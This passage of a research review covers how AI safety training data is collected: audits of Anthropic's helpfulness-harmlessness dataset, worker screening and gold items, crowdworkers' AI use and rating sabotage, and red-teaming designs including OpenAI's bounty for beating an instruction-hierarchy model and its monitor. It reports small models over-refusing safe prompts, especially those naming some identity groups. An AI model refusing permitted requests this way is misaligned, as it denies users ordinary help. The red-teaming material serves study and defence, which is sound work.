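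The 11.8% figure matters less for Anthropic's intended use because a reward model learns from the order of two answers, and "B is less harmful than A" can be true and useful even when both are harmful. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google checked the order itself. They had an AI judge compare pairs from the whole dataset with similar pairs and decide which labels were wrong. It faulted 14.9% of a random sample of training pairs and 18.4% of a random sample of test pairs. The team collected no new human labels to check these figures, and AI judges disagree too. The main judge confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three judges the team tried, each from a different company, agreed on only 38 of them. Repairing the suspect training labels raised a model's accuracy on the test set only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.0%.

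### What small models learned from the data

Many later users train a model to imitate the preferred answer before they use the comparison between the two, which makes that answer's low quality matter a lot. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with three older models that had had little or no safety training, and then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

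They tested the results on 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the percentage of safe prompts refused, followed by the percentage of unsafe prompts refused.

| Model | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Full dataset without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 34 / 61 | 23 / 49 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16 / 44 | 17 / 39 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26 / 63 | 21 / 59 |

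Training on the harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. The test counted some responses as refusals that weren't, because it looked for phrases like "I'm sorry" and the trained models often apologized for not understanding the question, much as the preferred answers in the dataset do. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone.

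The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness conversations, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness ones. The auditors put 50 identity terms into otherwise identical prompts. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". When the auditors removed every training pair whose prompt contained one of the terms, about 4% of the dataset, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the terms. This is fairly good evidence that the models had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of a harmful request.

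It is less clear how far this applies to larger models. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models performed much better when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They also never trained their chatbots to imitate the preferred answers, so the experiment is more relevant to the dataset's later users than to Anthropic's own chatbots.

### Still a standard dataset in 2026

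By 2024 other researchers had cited the dataset's paper more than 1,000 times and used the data to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues read 100 of the most relevant papers citing it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a convenient benchmark for training on preferences, or cited it as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a drawback of safety training. Researchers tend to treat this trade-off as unavoidable, although Bai and colleagues had blamed it partly on their own instructions to workers.

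BeaverTails, a newer safety dataset with more than 300,000 labeled question-and-answer pairs, builds on Anthropic's attacks, so gaps in those attacks may have carried over. New papers also keep using Anthropic's original comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025) used all 161,000 training pairs to test a way of directing human feedback where it is most needed, and first trained its models to imitate the preferred answers. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) looked for features that predict which answer the workers preferred, and found that educational content was the strongest predictor. In March 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* called Anthropic's dataset "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

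Some users of the dataset seem to misunderstand what the workers did. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2026) describes the preferred answers as both more helpful and less harmful, but workers only ever judged one or the other. The dataset is also listed as *Anthropic HH-RLHF* in AIKosh, the Indian government's AI repository, where it has been downloaded three times.

These are mostly experiments with training methods, where a free and familiar dataset is useful even if many of its answers are poor. Companies that build the most popular chatbots now get their preference data from professional workforces, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

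Anthropic said in 2022 that it would host the released attacks but not correct them. The comparisons don't seem to have changed either, since both audits, two years apart, used 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Anyone who wants a cleaner version therefore has to make one.

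## How are workers selected, tested and checked?

The early projects chose their workers in different ways. OpenAI tested candidates for InstructGPT before giving them any work, while Anthropic let crowdworkers start and then looked at how well they wrote. Another OpenAI team, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), used a paid trial for *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web.

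| Project | Before the work | During the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Scale AI, 2019 | Scale AI taught a few trusted workers first | Hidden gold items and a running score for each worker |
| WebGPT | Paid trial of a few hours | About 100 tasks that the researchers also did |
| InstructGPT | Screening test in four parts | Questions and answers in a shared chat room |
| Redwood | Ten gold items, all of which had to be right | Audits, and two labels for each test item |
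| Anthropic | Mechanical Turk's own "master" qualification | Spot checks of writing |

### Recruitment

The choice of marketplace can matter more than any later test. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a marketplace geared toward academic research. They admitted only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98% on either marketplace, meaning earlier customers had accepted nearly all their work. They still suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk workers of using AI to write answers, compared with 8% on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

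An approval rate is a weak filter for choosing workers because researchers approve almost every submission. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had approved more than 99% of the submissions on record for 408 Prolific workers.

Anthropic used Mechanical Turk, but only American workers with the "master" qualification, after spot checks suggested that work from the general and international pools was considerably worse. It also hired on Upwork, where it found high-quality conversations easier to get, but Mechanical Turk workers were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

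A few people usually do most of the work, so one poorly chosen worker can affect much of the data. WebGPT had 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, and the five most productive supplied about half the data.

### Entry tests

Ouyang and colleagues tested candidate labelers for InstructGPT in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to indirectly build a team that knew about many groups.

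The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6. The researchers treated them as guides and made the final choice by judgement, using anonymized results.

Redwood's test was much shorter. Ziegler and colleagues gave each candidate ten snippets that staff had already labeled, and the candidate had to get all ten right. If a candidate labels each snippet correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of passing is p¹⁰. The table compares this rule with two less strict ones.

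| Worker's accuracy | 10 of 10 right | At least 9 of 10 | At least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 38% | 7% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% | 98% |

Requiring a perfect score on a ten-item test keeps out most weak workers, but it also turns away two in five of those who are 95% accurate. A 20-item test with one mistake allowed keeps out more of the weak workers and turns away fewer of the accurate ones. Retakes weaken any of these rules. With two attempts at the ten-item test, the chance that a worker who is 80% accurate will pass rises from 11% to 20%.

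A useful test also needs a far higher share of stories with injuries than a random sample contains. Only 2.4% of Redwood's random stories contained an injury, so a worker who always answered "No" would be almost 98% accurate on them. Given a test of ten random stories, she would get all ten right 78% of the time.

### Paid trials and training

WebGPT's tasks were too long for a quick test. Researching and writing an answer took about 15 minutes and comparing two answers took about 10, so a three-hour trial would produce only about 12 answers or 18 comparisons. The researchers checked this work by hand, which is slow. But contractors comparing answers could also mark which claims had support, and a reviewer can learn more from those marks than from the final choice alone.

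Nakano and colleagues also did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler, which let them compare each labeler's answers with their own and with those of the other labelers. The set would take each labeler about 17 hours, which is a lot for a small project.

People who pass still have to learn the task. Nakano and colleagues gave their WebGPT contractors a video and a detailed document, and Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs before the work began and answered questions in a chat room. The WebGPT team also surveyed its contractors three times and asked, among other things, whether they had found any shortcuts. A similar question might have revealed early on that some workers in the 2019 summarization project were treating copying as a sign of accuracy. The WebGPT surveys covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so the mostly favorable answers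 leave out anyone who quit before then.

### Hidden gold items and audits

A worker can pass a test and become careless afterwards. In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues left this problem to Scale AI. Scale had several trusted workers label a large set of items and kept the ones they agreed on as "gold" items. It mixed these into freelancers' ordinary work and used the results to keep a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. That estimate partly determined how often a freelancer saw gold items, and Scale removed freelancers who did badly.

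Even a simple version of such a score can work quickly. Suppose a careful worker picks the correct answer out of four 80% of the time, a guesser is right 25% of the time, and a new worker is equally likely to be either. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she is careful by 0.80/0.25, or 3.2, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. After three correct answers and one mistake, the chance that she is careful is 90%. After two of each, it is 42%. Small differences in accuracy take much longer to detect. A worker who gets 80 of 100 gold items right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere between 72% and 88%.

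Scale's gold items became easier to recognize during the project. They came from the original model, so at first they looked just like the real items. As training changed the model's writing, an attentive worker could have learned to spot the gold items and tried hard only on those. They were probably also easier than average, because Scale had kept only those on which its trusted workers agreed. Much of the training depended on choices between very similar answers, where agreement is rare.

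The form of the question also affects how easy it is to cheat. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. When most correct ratings were 7 or 8, a worker could pass the filter by giving those numbers without reading anything. A worker who has to choose the best of four answers has no such safe guess.

Published label counts leave out the cost of all this checking. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short project, the work spent finding good workers can easily exceed the work spent on the labels the researchers use. A team can spread the cost by keeping its good workers for the next task.

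Redwood relied more on audits. Staff checked a sample of each labeler's work. Two workers labeled each item in the test set, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements, but 89% of the training snippets had only one label. This was a sensible way to divide the budget, since mistakes in a test set affect every result that uses it. If two workers each mislabel 5% of items independently, they will both be wrong on only 0.25%, and the auditor will see the rest of the mistakes. A second label helps much less when both workers have misread the instructions in the same way.

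Anthropic's researchers judged people by their writing instead. They assessed how sophisticated and varied the conversations were from the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept working with those who wrote well, and they banned a few people whose work was very poor. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge a chatbot's answers well. That is plausible, and reading a conversation is quick, but they did not select anyone for the quality of their labels. Their workers later agreed with them less often than OpenAI's contractors had agreed with OpenAI's researchers, though the tasks were different.

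### Estimating accuracy without gold items

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate, for medical records, how often each person is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers now use it for crowdsourced labels, where it can identify inaccurate workers without gold items.

The method gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely she is to choose each label for each true answer. A cautious worker might catch 98% of harmful answers but also flag 30% of harmless ones, and her matrix would contain both figures. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes how the calculation alternates between two steps:

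1. Use the current confusion matrices to estimate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to update every worker's confusion matrix.

A majority vote can supply the first guess, and the steps repeat until the estimates settle. For one item, the first step is

P(c | labels) ∝ P(c) × h₁(c) × h₂(c) × h₃(c) …

Here c is a possible true answer, P(c) is how common it is, and h₁(c) is the chance that worker 1 would give the label she gave if c were true. Suppose harmful and harmless answers are equally common. Ana is 95% accurate, while Ben and Cal are each 60% accurate. Ana labels an answer harmful, and the other two label it harmless. The value for "harmful" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for "harmless" it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore about 89%, although the majority labelled it harmless.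 In the second step, this answer counts as 0.89 of a harmful answer and 0.11 of a harmless one in each worker's record.

The method needs several labels per item, so it would be of little use on Redwood's training set. It would suit the 5% of questions in the 2019 project that five workers each answered.

It also depends on two assumptions, set out in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021): each worker behaves the same way throughout, and workers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Real workers learn, get tired and sometimes cheat. The method also ignores how difficult individual items are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, a model that gives each item a difficulty and each worker a single level of ability. Unlike this method, GLAD assumes symmetric errors, so it cannot represent a worker who flags too much but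 misses little.

Shared mistakes do the most damage. If nine workers out of ten misread an instruction in the same way, the method will probably conclude that the tenth is unreliable. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of workers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine workers and a correlation of 0.44, there are only about two effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a loss of this size among nine AI models that judged the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and no way of weighting their votes could have produced the right answer.

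*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference-labelling tasks typically have no true answer, because people may legitimately prefer different things. Dawid and Skene's method still infers one, and rates workers who often disagree with it as less accurate.

### Does screening select people who share the researchers' views?

A screening test that measures agreement with the researchers may exclude careful people whose opinions differ. The finished labels will then look more consistent than a wider group's would.

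There is good evidence that annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined 100 posts from a dataset on sexism and 100 from one on emotions, all of them posts on which annotators had disagreed. A reasonable person could defend most of the minority labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that treating such labels as noise silences minorities, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety.

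InstructGPT is a useful test of whether screening shaped the results, because two of its four screening criteria measured agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their labels for training. The unscreened labelers agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labelers did. They also liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened labelers did, so screening didn't create that preference.

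But this was an easy comparison. The screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with very different values can agree that a chatbot should follow instructions. They might still disagree over a joke about religion, so the result is weak evidence about contested answers. Both groups also came from the same vendors.

In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. This suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of a few individuals. All of these labelers had presumably passed the screening, so the experiment cannot show what the people who were screened out would have chosen.

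The objection is therefore serious for judgements about offensive or sensitive text. It is much weaker for a task like Redwood's, where the goal is for workers to apply a written definition as the researchers would. A team can reduce the problem by using only clear cases as gold items, so that the test measures whether workers understood the instructions rather than whether they share the researchers' opinions.

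### How often do workers use AI?

Most of these checks are based on the assumption that a person did the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested that assumption by paying Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of typing and pasting. Later studies found levels of AI use ranging from very low to very high.

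| Study | Work | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries on Mechanical Turk, 2023 | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey on Mechanical Turk, 2025 | 84% of 49 workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Survey on Prolific, 2025 | 8% of 50 workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Studies of all kinds on Prolific, 2022–2026 | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

Sehgal and colleagues have the strongest evidence, at least for Prolific. Their 408 workers donated their ChatGPT histories, and the researchers matched the conversations to the times when each person was working. The other two studies had to infer AI use from signs such as pasted text, and summarizing particularly suits a chatbot. The 1% figure could still be too low, because it covers only ChatGPT and most of the workers also used other AI services, or too high, because it comes from people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

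ChatGPT use also varied widely among workers, despite the low average. About 68% of them had used it on a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A team with a few dozen workers might hire none of these heavy users, or might get a tenth of its data from one of them.

None of these studies looked at safety labeling, but more than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector checks only free text, so it can't check a preference label, which is just a click. Workers also had little reason to fear losing pay, since customers had paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study that had a payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

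Workers' use of AI can make bad data look good. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw an AI model's suggested labels moved toward them, without working any faster. The model's performance then appeared much better when measured against those people's labels. A safety test that uses such labels could make the tested model look better than it is. Workers who consult the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, which share training data and often belong to the same model family. Agreement among workers could therefore rise as their labels get worse.

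Gold items offer only partial protection, since a chatbot may answer them correctly. Xu and Malkin found that three leading chatbots all answered their reading comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the workers they suspected of using AI did, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected workers may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

Preventing AI use is also difficult. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers not to use AI and found no sign of it, but only four of the 50 workers in the original group had looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of workers seemed to use AI even though Xu and Malkin had disabled copying and pasting, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

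### Dismissals and unreliable detectors

In September 2026, contractors who help train OpenAI's models told Cox that people lose their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but these figures are too vague to give a rate. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. One contractor admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

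An internal document barred reviewers of contractors' work from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. Detectors may have improved since, but false alarms remain a problem when AI use is rare. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 2% of human work. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, it will catch six of them and wrongly flag about 20 human-written ones.

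The reviewers had to judge the overall pattern instead, looking for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. These signs aren't very reliable either. Xu and Malkin had two people rate how likely each response was to come from AI. The raters passed 11 workers whose pasting or own admission pointed to AI use, and suspected six others who showed neither sign. The suspected AI users also tended to take longer, so fast work didn't help identify them. Even so, researchers rely heavily on style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written responses, and 64% of those 44 had noticed the writing style.

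The document's instructions also barred reviewers from explaining their suspicions, because contractors could then learn what to hide. This is a reasonable way to protect the method, but it gives a wrongly accused contractor little chance to respond. Using evidence from many tasks would be fairer than relying on one suspicious answer, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining each worker's quality signals across studies. Recording keystrokes would also help, but it would mean more surveillance.

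### Deliberately bad ratings

Random or deliberately bad ratings are harder to detect. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about paying no attention and choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too. This is a single anonymous account, so it can't show how common sabotage is.

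Occasional sabotage is more dangerous than constant sabotage, which would be fairly easy to deal with. A worker who always picks the worse of two answers will fail the gold items, and Dawid and Skene's method can even correct for her by reversing her choices. But a worker who is normally 95% accurate and deliberately reverses one choice in ten is still 86% accurate overall, which would look respectable in most projects.

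The contractor's doubts about making a difference also apply less to small teams. In WebGPT, five people supplied half the data, or about a tenth each on average. If one such worker in a similar project reversed her choices only on questions about self-harm, roughly a tenth of the labels on that subject would be wrong, and her overall score might barely change.

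## How do instructions and pay shape the data?

Even careful workers tend to produce whatever their instructions and pay encourage. Workers given open-ended instructions by Anthropic, for example, produced no attacks involving harmful code. Two later projects at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave workers much narrower assignments.

### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions using web searches. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A worker saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and marked whether it had.

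To test this approach, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot. In 538 of them, workers tried to make it break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other workers then checked every conversation against all the harm rules.

Workers given a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the other workers rarely seemed to think of even though it was on their list. Annotators also agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53, corrected for chance) than when they judged the same conversations for harm in general (0.37).

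The rules also helped in training classifiers. A classifier that checked each rule separately scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that checked for any violation scored 0.77. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule classifier still scored 0.81, so naming the rules improved the score more than doubling the data did.

But workers trying to break the general rule found harms that no specific rule covered. At least 19 of their conversations, about 3%, contained misinformation or hazardous information of this kind. A worker with one narrow rule to break has little reason to look for such harms. It therefore makes sense to assign most workers a specific rule, give some the general one, and write new rules for the harms that they find.

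### Combining rules, situations and groups

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) went further by using software to assemble a different assignment for each conversation. Each assignment specified a rule, a level of pressure (low, medium or high) and a situation to act out, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The worker chose only the topic. In January 2024, 225 workers held 8,360 conversations this way.

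Because the software chose the targets at random, the researchers could compare groups fairly. Neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone, but certain combinations did, and the chatbot was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-White women. Workers who choose their own targets would probably not attack each combination often enough to show this. However, covering every combination takes many more conversations. Four racial groups and two genders make eight combinations, and separate results for three levels of pressure make 24, which would require 2,400 conversations at 100 each.

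Half the attacks on each group were supposed to come from its own members, who might know the relevant stereotypes better. Members' attacks did not succeed significantly more often than outsiders' (26% against 29%).

Weidinger and colleagues also compared coverage. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's attacks, the DEF CON event and a set that ordinary users had flagged as bad, and sorted them all into 20 clusters by subject.

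| Source | Three largest clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender bias, racism, medicine | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, creative and sexual writing, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training, personal data, passwords | 43% |
| Flagged by users | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% |

By this count, STAR's conversations were no more spread out than the others. The researchers mainly gained control over where the attacks were concentrated, which is useful if they know what they are looking for. All three red-teaming projects largely missed what bothered ordinary users. The clusters for advice and for software and images held 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red-teaming ones. Users may have flagged many of those conversations because the answers were useless rather than harmful, and STAR's workers could not upload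 documents as real users might. Still, neither assigned topics nor free choice produced many conversations in these clusters.

Detailed assignments also take effort to follow. Weidinger and colleagues used only five settings because workers can keep a limited amount in mind, and they suggest that experts treat the assignment as a starting point. A fixed list of harms will always leave something out. When reviewers sorted a sample of Anthropic's attacks by subject, they often had to choose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list with free exploration.

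### What changes with the wording?

In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. The rest concern the exercise around it:

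- who takes part, and whether they also judge the answers
- what they attack, and what is off limits
- how the organizers score success, and in what format attackers report it
- how long attackers have, whether they all work at the same time, and what they earn

Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert. Some reports did not describe the instructions workers received.

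The researchers then simulated the effect of changing the instructions. They took instructions from five exercises with human attackers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For loss of autonomy, the broadest version named just that harm, the middle one named copyright violations, and the narrowest added a request for a long passage from a particular novel.

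This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automatic procedure refined them against five models with downloadable weights, giving 22,500 attacks in total. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
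|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific request | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four features had a statistically significant effect, but the researchers deliberately varied only the level of detail, and its effect depended on the kind of harm. For psychological harm, specific requests had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For the other two, success fell as the instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. The levels also differ in more than detail. Few people would think of copyright violation as a loss of autonomy, and models resist some specific requests much more strongly than others.

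The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because these were part of the original five texts. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's instructions had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's defined harm. The seven-point gap for examples comes from comparing two organizations' instructions with three others', which differed in many other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, the effects of examples and definitions were significant only after they dropped the term that allowed for other differences between the five texts.

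They also conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. By their estimate, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. But this comparison covers only the five open models. Adding a much better protected commercial model raises the factor for model choice to about 5.7. Against that model alone, the length of the instructions made no significant difference.

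The simulations involved no people, and Feffer and colleagues do not present them as a substitute for a study that does. A language model doesn't get bored, ask a colleague what a rule means or hurry because each attack earns money. The researchers suspect that definitions lowered success by triggering refusals. A paid worker is less likely to refuse and may attack better if she knows what counts as harm. In the Sparrow experiment, which did involve people, naming a rule helped participants get the model to break it.

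The simulations are a good reason to publish the instructions along with any attack success rate, and to try a few versions on a handful of workers before collecting a large dataset. But they are weak evidence about how long instructions for people should be.

### Pay by the task and by the hour

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and its Upwork workers $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that the Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to at least $15 to $19 an hour. Working faster would raise hourly earnings only for the Mechanical Turk workers.

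Ganguli and colleagues think this is why some Mechanical Turk workers used templates. One template asked for an insulting word starting with a certain letter for a certain kind of person, so the worker only had to change the letter and the person. Twenty kinds of people and 26 letters would make 520 attacks, not far below the average for Anthropic's 50 most active workers. Researchers learn very little from such attacks after the first few.

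Workers paid by the task also earn less when the software is slow. Anthropic's rejection-sampling chatbots, which generated 16 answers and showed two, took longer to reply. Workers reported the delay, and Bai and colleagues raised the workers' pay.

Hourly pay may be one reason Anthropic got better conversations on Upwork, though the two marketplaces also attract different people. Weidinger and colleagues also paid for time, so that workers had no reason to rush. Their conversations took about 12 minutes each, compared with an estimated six or less at Anthropic, but their instructions also encouraged longer conversations.

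Workers paid by the hour earn the same whether they keep looking for new attacks or make little effort, so the team has to read their work, or at least track idle time, as Redwood did.

### A shared bounty at OpenAI

Paying for success gives workers a reason to keep trying, but a fixed sum per success would draw them to the easiest targets. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, used at OpenAI in March 2026. The researchers had trained GPT-5-Mini to obey the instruction with the most authority when instructions conflict. For example, if a company tells a chatbot never to reveal a PIN, the chatbot should refuse a user who tries to talk it into doing so. A short program decided whether the model had failed, so workers had nothing to gain from the kind of borderline cases that troubled Redwood.

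The 127 workers lived across the United States, and about half had a bachelor's degree. They attacked three systems: the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers. There were 19 types of task. Each worker attacked ten combinations of system and task type, and could keep revising an attack after it failed.

Workers received base pay. For each combination, OpenAI also offered a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510.

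To see how this rewards hard targets, suppose that all 17 workers have the same chance of success, q, and work independently. A worker who succeeds can then expect to receive

bounty = 30 × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁷] / q

The last column of the table applies this formula to the success rates that OpenAI measured.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Expected bounty for a success |
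|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | $83 |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | $225 |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | $302 |

The scheme would pay workers more than three times as much for beating the best-protected system as for beating the original model. A second success on the same combination earns nothing, so workers have little reason to reuse a template, but also no reason to look for a second, different attack. The scheme therefore suits measurement better than collecting varied training data.

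Workers earn less under this scheme if they share a successful attack. A worker who is the only one to beat a target gets $510. If she tells one coworker, who also succeeds, she gets $255. If she tells all 16 coworkers and they all succeed, she gets $30. Guo and colleagues wanted to discourage sharing because it would make individual workers look more capable than they were.

Friends could still get around this. Suppose a participant and two other people have beaten the target, so each receives $170. If she passes her attack to a friend, her share falls to $127.50, but she and the friend together collect $255, at the expense of the other two winners.

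The drop from 36.2% to 11.7%, or from about 98 successes to 31 in almost the same number of tasks, is too large to be chance. The monitor's effect is less certain, because the difference between 31 successes and 19 could be chance, and workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system. Guo and colleagues take the higher number of attempts on the trained models as a sign of more effort, but some of that increase would appear anyway if workers stopped once they had succeeded. OpenAI did not give a comparison group flat pay, so nobody can tell how much the bounty contributed.

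### Revising instructions when cases are unclear

Workers will find cases that even careful instructions don't settle. Some come up before the main collection. Anthropic's staff ran pilot experiments and changed the design as they went, and later answered reviewers' questions in a shared Slack channel. But workers only ask about a rule if they notice that it's unclear, and two people can read the same rule differently and both feel sure they're right.

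Weidinger and colleagues had a good way of finding such cases. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice in writing. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave her own rating and reasons.

The explanations showed which words in the rules led annotators to disagree. One rule barred the chatbot from promoting hatred, and annotators disagreed about whether a story that describes discrimination also promotes it, whether a disclaimer makes a list of stereotypes acceptable, and whether the chatbot is at fault if the attacker tricked it. Under another rule, they disagreed about whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity.

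A team can settle some of these questions by adding a sentence to the instructions, for example that fiction counts. But if annotators agree on what "promote" means and still disagree about whether a passage demeans people like them, a new sentence would only hide the disagreement, and it is better to keep both ratings.

Any change to the instructions also makes the older labels inconsistent with the new ones. If a team decides halfway through that fiction counts, a chatbot may seem to get worse because annotators have become stricter. The team should record which version of the instructions each label followed and relabel the cases that the change affects. If annotators wrote explanations, the team can find those cases more easily by searching for words like "story". The people attacking the model need the new version too, or they will keep avoiding stories that now count as failures.

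## How much do annotators agree, and what does label noise do?

Two annotators who follow the same instructions will still label some answers differently. Their agreement rate can be a poor guide to their accuracy. If they misread an instruction in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label. Careful annotators may also disagree because a question has no single answer.

### Measuring agreement

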